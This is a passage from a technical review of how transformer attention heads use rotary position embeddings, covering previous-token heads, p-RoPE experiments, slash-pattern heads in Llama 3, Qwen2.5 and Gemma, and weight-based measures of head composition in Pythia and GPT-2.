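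This result counts against a common explanation of RoPE's success. Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, argued that it is useful because attention scores decay as tokens get further apart. The scores do decay if every query and key is the same constant vector, because the query and key are aligned in every pair of dimensions at distance 0 and rotate out of alignment as the distance grows. But if the key is ahead of the query by 50 steps of rotation in every pair, the score rises until distance 50 and then falls.

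Barbero and colleagues also show that if queries and keys are independent random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, their expected score is zero at every distance. This is weaker evidence, since trained queries and keys aren't independent. It shows that RoPE doesn't impose decay, but trained models could still learn it.

Some models learn something close to a penalty on distance when they can adjust their own rotary frequencies. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. A single pair of dimensions, which takes about 2.2 times the training length to make a full turn, came to dominate the position signal. It lowered the scores of distant tokens, most strongly at around half the training length. Removing this pair raised the loss by 0.76 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss), 11 times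 as much as removing any other. Models with fixed frequencies had no such pair. A penalty on distance can therefore be useful, but it isn't a property of rotation itself, and previous-token heads don't depend on it.

### The apostrophe head

Another head in Gemma's first layer attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe. In "I'm", which Gemma splits into "I", an apostrophe and "m", the head at "m" attends to the apostrophe. When the previous token is anything else, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. Its attention depends on both content and position, and it uses slow and fast pairs together.

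An apostrophe one position back scores about 7 and the start marker about 2. This difference of 5 gives the apostrophe about 150 times as much attention as the start marker. All other tokens, including apostrophes further back, score between roughly 0 and −12. Without an apostrophe one position back, the start marker has the highest score.

Most of the start marker's score comes from pair 119 of 128, which turns by only 0.0002 radians per token. For tokens other than the start marker, Barbero and colleagues give these approximate vectors:

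- query (−4.1, 11.3)
- key of an ordinary token (11.2, −3.5)
- key of the start marker (−2.5, 1.3)

The query's dot product is −85.5 with the ordinary key and +24.9 with the start marker's. Attention divides these by √256 = 16, which gives −5.3 and +1.6. This one pair therefore adds 6.9 more to the start marker's score than to any other token's.

If the apostrophe has about the same key in this pair as other tokens, the remaining 127 pairs must add about 12 to raise its score to 7. They can add this much only when the apostrophe is one position back, because more distant apostrophes have negative scores. Barbero and colleagues attribute this contribution to the fastest pairs, which are visibly long in the head's keys, but they do not quantify it and did not test the head with those pairs removed.

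*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) returns to this head and compares it to an if-else statement. The paper reports that the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head writes very little into the residual stream when it attends to the start marker. The hand-built induction head works the same way when it has no match, attending to the start marker, which its OV circuit ignores.

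The apostrophe head is also relevant to Wendler's question of whether one previous-token head copies the whole vocabulary or several heads each copy part of it. Gemma's first layer has both a head that attends to the previous token, whatever it is, and a head reserved for one kind of token. This is a single example, and attention patterns alone don't show how much of a token's identity head 8 passes on.

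Barbero and colleagues call the slow pairs semantic, meaning that they carry information about content. In the one head where they worked out what a slow pair does, it only separates the start marker from all other tokens, which is a very simple kind of content. They infer mostly from the lengths that slow pairs also match one word with another, as an induction head needs. Bento's finding that strong induction heads depend little on rotation is more direct evidence for this matching.

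### Slow pairs in long texts

Slow pairs still rotate, and over enough steps the rotation comes arbitrarily close to every possible angle. Barbero and colleagues use this to prove that, if the text is long enough, a head with only one rotary pair can't keep nearly all its attention on a target token wherever that token is. At some distance the target's score becomes negative, and at some other distance a competitor's becomes positive. When the two tokens are placed at those distances, the head attends to the wrong one.

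The vectors for pair 119 make it possible to estimate when this would happen in the apostrophe head. The table gives the pair's contribution to the score, after division by 16, if the weights stayed the same and the text grew:

| Distance in tokens | Start marker | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −5.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.1 | −8.8 |
| 8,000 | 1.3 | −6.6 |
| 12,000 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 16,000 | −1.7 | 6.3 |

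Up to 8,000 tokens, about the length of Gemma's context, the pair rotates only a quarter turn and both contributions keep their signs. At 12,000 tokens, the contributions have almost vanished. At 16,000, the pair would strongly favour distant ordinary tokens over the start marker. Training evidently produced vectors that work over the length it used, and nothing in it selected for vectors that work beyond that length.

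In practice, a larger base can delay the problem until much longer contexts. Over Llama 3.1's full context of 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 0.31 radians, and a match keeps 95% of its score. The theorem rules out perfect reliability at unlimited length with one pair, but it doesn't show that a real model fails at the lengths it was built for.

### p-RoPE

If slow pairs are useful because they hardly rotate, they should work at least as well with no rotation. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which keeps the fastest fraction p of the pairs at their usual frequencies and stops the others from rotating. p-RoPE is ordinary RoPE when p = 1 and NoPE when p = 0.

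Pythia's partial rotation also leaves some coordinates unrotated, but its rotating pairs span nearly the whole range of frequencies. In a head with 64 coordinates and the default base, Pythia's eight rotating pairs take between 6 and about 20,000 tokens to make a full turn. p-RoPE with p = 0.25 also rotates eight pairs, but the slowest takes only 47 tokens.

Barbero and colleagues trained models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Training ran for 10,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. The base was 10,000 unless the table gives another value. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The last column converts the Wikipedia results into differences in loss.

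| Scheme | Wikipedia perplexity | FlanV2 perplexity | Wikipedia loss relative to RoPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.8594 | 6.6429 | +0.085 |
| RoPE | 4.4627 | 6.4429 | 0 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 | −0.003 |
| 0.75-RoPE | 4.4414 | 6.4422 | −0.005 |
| 0.25-RoPE | 4.5302 | 6.5111 | +0.015 |
| Partial rotation of 75% | 4.4537 | 6.4562 | −0.002 |
| Fastest 25% unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 | −0.001 |

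0.75-RoPE has the lowest perplexity on both datasets, but by a tiny margin. It improves on RoPE by 0.005 nats on Wikipedia, an eighteenth of the gap between RoPE and NoPE, and by 0.0001 nats on FlanV2. The paper gives one result per setting and doesn't estimate how much results would vary between training runs.

As a rough guide to that variation, the loss of Karypis and colleagues' models with 217 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002 nats between random seeds. At that size, p-RoPE with p = 0.5 or 0.75 beat RoPE by 0.0006 nats, well within the noise. With p = 0.75, their larger models also improved slightly, by about 0.001 nats at 608 million parameters. With p = 0.25, the loss was 0.017 nats higher than with RoPE, close to the 0.015 in Barbero and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment.

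The Wikipedia gain of 0.005 nats might be real, since it is larger than this noise, but the models and data are too different for the comparison to be conclusive. There is much better evidence that stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs does no harm, as the theory predicted. Karypis and colleagues' results with learned frequencies also support this. Across model sizes and random seeds, training left the fast pairs close to their usual frequencies and slowed the slow ones almost to a stop.

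The last row of the table fits the theory less well. With the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated, the fastest remaining pair turns by only 0.1 radians per token. If a previous-token head weighted all its pairs equally, the previous token's lead over its neighbours would shrink by a factor of nearly 100. Yet the Wikipedia loss was no worse than with full RoPE, and the FlanV2 loss was only 0.004 nats higher. The model may have used much longer queries and keys, or worked out positions over several layers, or these losses may depend little on previous-token heads. Barbero and colleagues don't report which heads the model had, so it's unclear which explanation is right. The result does suggest that Gemma 7B's use of the very fastest pairs is convenient but perhaps not necessary.

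### Adoption in later models

Several recent open models rotate only some of the coordinates in each head. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-Next as rotating 25% and GLM-4.5 as rotating 50%, while Llama and most Qwen models rotate all of them. Qwen's developers claimed that partial rotation helps with longer texts. Khan and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that rotating 10% or more of the coordinates gave nearly the same loss as rotating all of them. Rotating only two coordinates per head, or none, was clearly worse.

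This seems to conflict with the poor results for 0.25-RoPE, but the range of rotation speeds probably matters more than the number of rotating pairs. A few pairs spread over the whole range can represent both short and long distances, whereas 0.25-RoPE has only pairs that complete a turn within about 50 or 60 tokens in the two experiments.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 uses p-RoPE, with p = 0.25 and a base of 1 million, in its global layers, which attend to the whole context. Most of its layers are local, attending only to a window of recent tokens, and use ordinary RoPE with a base of 10,000. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 50 local layers with a window of 1,024 tokens and 10 global layers in the version with 31 billion parameters. The low value of p therefore affects only a sixth of that version's layers, unlike in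 the experiments where it did harm.

Gemma 4's adoption of p-RoPE is weak evidence that it improves the matching of content, because the motive was partly to save memory. Google DeepMind credits p-RoPE, together with the reuse of keys as values, with reducing the stored keys and values of the global layers by 37.5%. That figure matches a scheme that stores, for each token, one unrotated vector as both key and value and a rotated copy of a quarter of that vector, or 1.25 vectors instead of 2.

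The design suits both steps of the induction circuit. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives frequencies for Gemma 4 at which every rotating pair in a global layer completes a turn within about 200 tokens. The other three quarters of the pairs don't rotate, so they match content equally well at any distance. The fastest pairs rotate in both kinds of layer, so a previous-token head could form in either.

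## Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma: heads that attend at a fixed distance

A previous-token head needs a constant part in its queries and keys, which could come from a bias or from something the token vectors share. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng and colleagues found both sources in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They also found that this part is only roughly constant, and that previous-token heads depend far more on the fast pairs than on the others.

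### Finding the heads

If a head always attends r tokens back, its attention weights form a diagonal line in a plot of the attention matrix, hence the "slash" in the title. A head's average slash score at distance r is

s(r) = average over texts of 1/(N−r) · Σ_(i>r) a(i, i−r)

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j and N is the length of the text. Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant at distance r if s(r) is at least 0.1. They used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of tasks on long documents, and cut each to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions, because early tokens attract unusually large amounts of attention. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.001.

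At distance 1, the paper lists 39 of Gemma's 448 heads, 50 of Llama's 1,024 and 86 of Qwen's 784, and they occur from the first layer to the last. At distance 4, it lists only five heads across the three models.

A score of 0.1 is a low threshold for a previous-token head, since a head that meets it can still put 90% of its attention on other positions. The table gives the three highest-scoring heads at distance 1 in each model, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Gemma's head 7 in layer 0 is probably the one that Barbero and colleagues call head 8. The next subsection explains the last two columns.

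| Model | Layer, head | Score on LongBench | Score on random tokens | Queries: share in one direction | Keys: share in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0, 7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma | 19, 13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Gemma | 13, 3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Llama 3 | 0, 2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 |
| Llama 3 | 14, 26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
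| Llama 3 | 1, 20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 | 21, 15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13, 13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0, 6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |

Only Gemma's first head comes close to the hand-built head on ordinary text. A head with a score of 0.333 could give a third of its attention to the previous token at every position, or all of it at a third of the positions, much like Gemma's apostrophe head.

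For the random-token test, Cheng and colleagues made 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, drawing each token independently and uniformly from the model's whole vocabulary. Most slash-dominant heads kept at least half of their score, and eight of the nine heads in the table scored higher on random tokens than on real text. The heads must therefore be finding the previous token by position.

Token content still affects these heads. If a head's queries and keys were identical for every token, its score would be the same on any text of a given length. Llama's head 20 in layer 1 scores 0.749 on random tokens but 0.333 on LongBench, so something in real text draws away more than half of the attention the previous token would otherwise get.

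### Nearly constant queries and keys

To measure how much a head's queries vary, Cheng and colleagues put all its queries for a text, before rotation, into a matrix with one row per token. The squares of the matrix's singular values σ_1, σ_2, ... give the amount of the rows' total squared length in each of several perpendicular directions. The share in the first direction, σ_1² / Σ σ_l², is 1 if all the queries point the same way. The researchers did the same for the keys.

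In each model, the average share over the slash-dominant heads was above 0.9 for at least one of the two, queries or keys. The residual vectors from which the heads compute them vary much more, with shares between 0.17 and 0.39 for the nine heads in the table. The lengths of the queries and keys are also steady, varying by at most about 12% on average. With both direction and length nearly fixed, the score depends almost entirely on distance:

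score(r) ≈ Σ_k A_k cos(f_k r − φ_k)

Each head has its own amplitudes A_k and angles φ_k, which hardly change from token to token. The hand-built head is the special case in which all the amplitudes are equal and φ_k = f_k. A theorem in the same paper shows that gradient descent produces a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer transformer, and near-constant vectors are one of the theorem's assumptions.

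The approximation is looser than the formula suggests. Even when 90% of the squared length lies in the main direction, the varying part of each vector is about a third as long as the constant part. The formula also requires both queries and keys to be constant, but in some heads the measurements establish this for only one of them. If the query is fixed and the keys vary, the score still depends on which token is at position j. In Qwen's head 13 of layer 13, about 30% of the keys' squared length lies outside the main direction, yet the head gives the previous token 90% of its attention on random text. The varying part of the keys may have little effect because it is nearly at right angles to the query, but the paper doesn't test this.

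Heads 20 and 21 in layer 1 of Llama 3 share the same keys because the model uses grouped-query attention. Head 20 attends most strongly at distance 1, while head 21 is slash-dominant at distance 2. Their different distances come only from their queries, as with the hand-built heads for one and two steps back.

### Where the constant part comes from

The trained heads, unlike the hand-built one, don't have rank-one weights. In Gemma's head 7 of layer 0, it takes 122 directions to cover 95% of the squared length of the query matrix W_Q, but only two to cover 95% of the squared length of the queries. Searching for heads with rank-one weights, as Wendler suggested, would therefore miss this head. Its queries are alike because of how the weights and the residual vectors combine.

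Cheng and colleagues traced this in the first layer, where the residual vectors are just token embeddings, so they could check every token in the vocabulary. In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings all make about the same angle with one axis, so they lie close to a cone. These models rescale every vector to a standard size before attention, so all tokens have similar components along that axis. W_Q and W_K respond much more strongly to the axis than to the directions in which tokens differ.

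For three first-layer heads in Gemma, the standard deviation of the component along the axis was 4% to 8% of its mean. For two such heads in Llama it was 20% to 34%, a much looser fit, but for a random direction it exceeded 900% in both models. The cone approximates the constant component in Wendler's recipe, so the model doesn't have to reserve a coordinate for it.

Qwen2.5 uses its biases. In head 6 of layer 0, the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of 7.1, while the key bias has a length of 467. The token hardly affects such a key. The query bias is more modest, 13.5 against 6.4 for the part that depends on the token. (One sentence in the paper has this comparison backwards, but its tables and its conclusion agree that the biases are larger.)

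This explanation covers only 21 of the 175 heads listed at distance 1, because the rest are in later layers. Qwen's later layers also have biases. In the later layers of Gemma and Llama, the queries and keys are also nearly constant, but the residual vectors there contain the output of all earlier layers, and the paper doesn't establish why the queries and keys vary so little.

### Removing some of the rotations

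Cheng and colleagues then tested which rotary pairs the heads rely on. They divided each head's 64 pairs into a fast, a middle and a slow third. In one third at a time, they left six evenly spaced pairs unrotated (1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 in the fast third) and recomputed the attention weights. By the frequency formula, pairs in Llama 3's fast third complete a turn in 6 to about 380 tokens, those in the middle third in about 470 to 28,000, and those in the slow third in about 35,000 or more.

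| Model | Layer, head | All pairs rotated | Six fast pairs unrotated | Six middle pairs unrotated | Six slow pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0, 7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma | 19, 13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma | 13, 3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3 | 0, 2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3 | 14, 26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
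| Llama 3 | 1, 20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5 | 21, 15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13, 13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0, 6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

In the Llama and Qwen heads, stopping six fast pairs lowers the score by 80% to 90%. Stopping six middle pairs lowers it by 1% to 15%, and stopping six slow pairs changes it by at most about 2%. Gemma's first head behaves like those in Llama.

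The other two Gemma heads drop by exactly the same amount whichever pairs stop rotating. Three different interventions are unlikely to have identical effects, so the baseline may come from a slightly different measurement. The paper also doesn't explain how it divided the 128 pairs in each Gemma head. These two heads are best left out of the argument.

The paper concludes that fast and middle pairs both matter for slash-dominant heads, but at distance 1 the middle pairs matter very little. This fits the hand-built model. If a Llama head weighted all its pairs equally, the fast third would provide more than 99.9% of the previous token's lead over the tokens on either side of it. The middle pairs rotate too slowly to separate neighbouring tokens, so they can only help distinguish the previous token from tokens further away.

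### False matches at other distances

For example, the hand-built head with three fast pairs scores 3 at distance 1 and 2.72 at its false match, distance 51. Adding pair 22, the fastest in the middle third, with its peak also at distance 1, changes these scores to 4 and 1.96. Pair 22 takes 129 tokens to complete a turn, so at distance 51 it is well out of alignment and contributes −0.76. The previous token's lead over distance 51 grows from 0.28 to 2.04, but its lead over distance 2 grows by only about 0.001. Pair 22 realigns at distance 130, so ruling out a false match there requires an even slower pair.

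In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed such false matches in a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. They averaged its attention over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens from a collection of books. A plot of the average shows a strong line at distance 1 and many fainter lines at greater distances, which they call ghost sub-diagonals. The fast pairs' contributions alternate between positive and negative as distance grows, and the ghost sub-diagonals appear at distances where enough of these contributions are positive at once.

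They also prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have scores arbitrarily close to the highest one. This is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' proof that a head can have a unique best distance, because the other scores can come close to the highest without equaling it. The new theorem doesn't give the text length at which a near-tie occurs, which depends on how many pairs the head uses and how it weights them.

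Du and colleagues then modified the model so that each pair contributes to the score only up to the distance at which it completes its first turn. The ghosts disappeared from this head but the line at distance 1 remained, so a previous-token head evidently doesn't need its fast pairs to contribute after their first turn. Without retraining, Qwen3-8B's score on the long-context benchmark HELMET rose from 35.7 to 40.0, and three of the other four models tested also improved.

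Cheng and colleagues also searched for slash patterns at distances of 500 to 5,000, with a much lower threshold of 0.001, and found them in Llama and Qwen. They treat these as the same phenomenon as the short-distance heads, but the long-distance patterns may instead be false matches of previous-token heads. Of the 20 Qwen heads with detailed results at these distances, 17 are also on the list for distance 1. About half of them have slash patterns at ten or more long distances, with no obvious purpose. Du and colleagues argue that some slash patterns are just by-products of rotation.

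The same frequency test supports this. In all 24 Llama and Qwen heads with results at long distances, stopping six fast pairs lowered the score. Stopping six middle pairs raised it in 15 of these heads, in one case from 0.0036 to 0.0103, as expected if the middle pairs normally suppress a false match. The score fell in the other nine, so middle pairs must sometimes help to create a false match instead. In two of Llama's previous-token heads, which have a false match 3,827 tokens back, stopping six slow pairs more than doubled the score, so the slow pairs suppress the false match there.

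### Rotary offset features

Slowly rotating pairs can lower the attention scores of distant tokens without completing a full rotation. In the preprint *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution to the score is lower at every distance within the context length than at distance 0.

The definition puts limits on the pair's speed and angle. The contribution is proportional to cos(f r − φ). It starts at cos φ, falls to its minimum at f r = φ − π, and returns to its starting value at f r = 2φ − 2π. For a context of L tokens, the pair must not get back there, so

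f < 2π/L and φ > π + L f/2

The contribution is largest at distance 0, but it may be negative even there. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a pair that contributes −35 nearby and −60 far away favours nearby tokens as much as one that contributes 25 nearby and 0 far away.

Jonasson studied one head of Phi-1 in detail. Phi-1 is a small Microsoft model that rotates only 16 pairs per head and has a context of 2,048 tokens. The head attends mainly to the current token and the one or two before it. Several pairs that rotate at low and middle frequencies produce this pattern. The pair with the longest query and key vectors, number 12 counting from zero, turns by about 0.001 radians per token, or about 2 radians over the whole context.

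Leaving pair 12 out of the sum makes no difference up to about 50 tokens, because the pair adds nearly the same amount to every score in that range. At longer distances, the sum of the other pairs repeatedly comes close to its short-distance value, so without pair 12 the head would attend to tokens there. Jonasson calculated this from the head's average query and key, and didn't remove the pair from the running model.

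Pair 12 also separates the end-of-text marker and the first line break from the other tokens. Of more than 800 tokens in the text, only these two have keys that line up with the query in this pair, and they receive a large share of the head's attention. In Gemma's apostrophe head, slow pair 119 similarly separates the start marker from all other tokens.

Offset features may account for many of the long slow pairs that Barbero and colleagues describe as carrying content. In Phi-1, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only about 30% of pairs are slow enough to be offset features, but these include 92% to 97% of the pairs with unusually long keys. The angle limit is less accurate, holding for 66% to 88% of the pairs with unusually long keys, so some long slow pairs must do something else, possibly matching content.

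Much of the apparent conflict between the Phi-1 head that relies on slow pairs and the frequency test in Llama and Qwen comes from how the pairs are labelled. A speed of 0.001 radians per token belongs to one of the four slowest pairs in Phi-1, but in Llama 3 it belongs to about pair 35 of 64, in the middle third. The heads also have different functions. A head that attends to a band of two or three tokens doesn't have to separate neighbours sharply, so it can work without the fastest pairs. Other heads in Phi-1, those with the longest vectors in the fastest pair, have φ close to 1 radian, which is that pair's rotation over one token and the value expected for a previous-token head.

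The frequency test could also have missed part of what slow pairs do, because removing a pair's rotation removes only its dependence on distance. The pair still contributes to the attention score and can still separate a start marker from other tokens.

### Letting each head learn its frequencies

In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the width of the attended window affects which RoPE frequencies a head uses. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to report whether a special token lay within a window of W tokens, centred at a fixed distance from the end of the text. With standard RoPE, the head used only a narrow range of its frequencies. These were high for W = 1 and became lower as W grew to 32, 128 and 512. Similarly, in signal processing, a narrow pulse needs high frequencies and a broad one needs mostly low frequencies. A previous-token head corresponds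 to W = 1, and the band in Phi-1 corresponds to a slightly wider window.

A head that needs only a few frequencies barely uses its other coordinates, so Wang and colleagues let each head learn its own frequencies, along with a factor that sharpens its attention as texts get longer. One head that already favoured fast-rotating pairs learned even higher frequencies, while another that favoured slow pairs learned lower ones. On average, the learned frequencies were lower in deeper layers. Still, all three models in Cheng's study have previous-token heads in their last layer.

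Learning the frequencies improves language modelling only slightly. In a model with 430 million parameters, the training loss was 2.692 with standard RoPE, 2.685 when all heads shared one set of learned frequencies, and 2.663 when each head learned its own. At 1.3 billion parameters, the full method reached 2.442, while p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated and uses the same frequencies in every head, reached 2.444. Separate frequencies may add so little because a standard head can already suppress unhelpful pairs by making its queries and keys small in those dimensions.

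Wang and colleagues have a stronger argument for treating heads differently when extending a model to longer texts. Dividing every position by s, so that a long text fits into the trained range, also divides every frequency by s. In a previous-token head, each φ_k still equals the original f_k, so the peak moves from distance 1 to distance s. Extending Llama 3 from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens this way would make the head attend eight tokens back until further training corrected it.

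Previous-token heads in trained models depend on fast pairs, since stopping the rotation of just six nearly disables the heads. But training can do without the fastest pairs. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the fastest quarter of its pairs unrotated, its loss was about as low as with full RoPE. Phi-1's banded head shows that slower pairs can pick out a few nearby tokens, but nobody has shown how a model without fast pairs would pick out exactly one.

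## Pythia-410m: K-composition read from the weights

If an induction head reads what a previous-token head writes, the weights of the two heads should be aligned. Hengyu Li's preprint *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tests this in Pythia-410m, a rotary model with 24 layers of 16 heads, and in GPT-2 small for comparison.

Li describes the statistic only in words, as the Frobenius overlap between the induction head's QK matrix and an earlier head's OV matrix. This matches the K-composition score of Elhage and colleagues, without their correction for random matrices:

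‖W_QK W_OV‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)

Here W_QK = W_Q^T W_K belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The score is high if the earlier head writes mostly in directions to which the later head's keys respond strongly. For each induction head, Li computed the score with every head in an earlier layer and ranked the results. (Head 5.2 is head 2 of layer 5, both counted from zero.)

| Model | Induction head | Earlier heads compared | Highest-scoring earlier head |
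|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.1 | 60 | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.5 | 60 | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 small | 6.9 | 72 | 4.11 |
| Pythia-410m | 8.6 | 128 | 5.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 10.9 | 160 | 5.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 11.14 | 176 | 5.2 |

In all six cases the highest-scoring head is the model's main previous-token head. On average, Pythia's head 5.2 places 95% of its attention on the previous token. The link was absent at the start of Pythia's training, so it isn't built into the architecture.

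If the three Pythia rankings were independent, a head named in advance would come first in all of them by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. They aren't independent, because a head that writes in widely read directions ranks high for many later heads. GPT-2's head 4.11 seems to be one of these. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that its output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. Pythia's three induction heads are set up to read head 5.2 more than they read any other head. Many later heads that do no induction may be too, but Li doesn't report where head 5.2 ranks for them.

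### The missing rotation

Li's QK matrix leaves out the rotation between W_Q^T and W_K, so the statistic is computed as if every record were at distance zero. In the hand-built circuit, moving the match for "Ada" from the slowest pair to the fastest stopped the circuit from working, but it doesn't change the statistic. The statistic also doesn't depend on sign, so an induction head that attended to everything except the matching record would score as well as one that worked.

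Leaving out the rotation probably matters little in Pythia-410m, because three quarters of each head's coordinates don't rotate. Of the eight pairs of coordinates that do, the three slowest turn by less than 0.2 radians over 50 tokens. At that distance, queries and keys match in 54 of the 64 coordinates almost as they would without rotation. The ranks could be misleading only if the induction heads did much of their matching in the five fastest pairs.

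Li's statistic uses the unrotated QK matrix, which is also the fixed part of the QK matrix in Bento's measure ρ. Bento found that strong induction heads tend to have a low ρ. In the two SmolLM2 models, the ten strongest induction heads are within the lowest 14% and 17% of ρ values. The unrotated matrix is therefore a reasonable stand-in for heads like these.

This reassurance is limited because Bento didn't test Pythia and because ρ averages over all the directions a head can read. A head with a low ρ could therefore still put one particular record into a fast pair. Bento calls ρ a measure of capacity because a head with a high ρ may ignore position on the inputs it actually gets.

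An experiment in the same abstract suggests that a moderately low ρ doesn't make a head independent of rotation. YaRN is a method for extending a model's context by rescaling its rotary frequencies. Bento applied it to Mistral-7B with a fourfold extension, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest ρ. On texts of 512 tokens, perplexity rose from 7.63 to 19.37 when all heads changed and to 12.92 when only half did. If the low-ρ half didn't depend on rotation, changing its frequencies should have done no further harm. (YaRN also changes how sharply heads attend, which may explain some of the difference.)

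Leaving out the rotation is riskier for Llama 3, which rotates every coordinate. Li includes Llama 3 8B in other analyses but gives no K-composition rank for it.

### Scores that rotation can't change

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the K-composition score on other grounds. A few directions with large weights can dominate it, and it changes substantially under routine preprocessing that simplifies a model's weights. They propose a measure that ignores the size of the weights, the projection kernel. It compares the subspace that the earlier head's W_O writes to with the subspace that the later head's W_K reads from:

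PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The θ_i are the principal angles between the subspaces, one for each dimension of the head. In GPT-2 small, where heads have 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, PK is 64 for identical subspaces and about 5.3 for random ones.

In rotary models, PK is the same at every distance because RoPE acts after W_K, so R W_K reads from the same directions of the residual stream as W_K. PK can therefore show whether a later head is able to read an earlier head's record, but not whether the match survives the rotation.

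In a two-layer attention-only model, PK was high when either of the top two previous-token heads was paired with the strongest induction head, and low for the other pairs shown. The K-composition score was high for only one of those two heads and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, PK also linked previous-token heads, including 4.11 and 5.6, to induction heads.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the measures on one rotary model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. They used heads that other researchers had labelled by function in a name-identification task, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". They ranked pairs of heads by the overlap between the earlier head's output and the later head's keys, then checked how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for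 a perfect ranking. The simplified score is the K-composition score computed from only W_K and W_O.

| Measure, output to keys | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.451 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| K-composition score | 0.352 | 0.157 | 0.275 |
| Simplified score | 0.359 | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Two general-purpose measures of similarity reached only about 0.1 in Qwen2, so the weights of a rotary model do contain usable information about which heads work together. Rotation preserves lengths, so it can't change the simplified score. The full K-composition score ignores the rotation, but that probably doesn't explain why it does worse than the simplified score in Qwen2, because the gap is about as large in BLOOM, which doesn't use RoPE. The test is fairly indirect, since it rewards finding any labelled heads and doesn't check whether previous-token heads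 pair with induction heads.

In models with grouped-query attention, such as Qwen2 and Llama 3, a measure that uses only W_K gives the same score to all the heads that share a W_K. In Llama, it could identify the group of four heads that reads a record, but not which head in the group uses it. Li's statistic includes W_Q, so it could distinguish between them.

A stricter test is whether each token's record matches its own token more than others. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer rotary model with one head per layer to copy repeated segments from 64-token sequences. They multiplied the second head's QK matrix by the first head's OV matrix and measured how far the diagonal of the product stood out from the other entries. A strong diagonal means that a token still matches itself after being copied into a record. Unlike the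 Frobenius norm, this score would be low or negative for a head that avoided matching records.

When the model learned to copy, the diagonal score rose abruptly, and so did the overlap between the main directions that the first head writes and the second head reads. The model could then copy longer segments than it had trained on, with tokens drawn from a different distribution. A one-layer model never learned the copying rule. The product leaves out the rotation here too, so the strong diagonal suggests that rotation only slightly disturbs how the trained model matches tokens. Based on further experiments on pretrained models as large as Llama-3 70B, Song and colleagues propose that early and late layers generally communicate through a shared subspace.

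### Rotational QK matrices

Li's main result is about the QK matrices of previous-token heads. As a map from one residual vector to another, a matrix can stretch, shrink or flip vectors along fixed axes, and it can also turn them. Its eigenvalues distinguish these effects. They are real for a pure stretch, while a turn through an angle θ has a pair of complex eigenvalues at angles θ and −θ. Li measures how rotational a QK matrix is by

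D = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|

where the sums run over the eigenvalues λ. D is |sin θ| for a pure turn and 0 for a symmetric matrix, which gives two vectors the same score whichever of them supplies the query. For random matrices with the same singular values as GPT-2's, D is about 0.61. These turns are in the matrix W_Q^T W_K itself and are separate from the rotations that RoPE applies.

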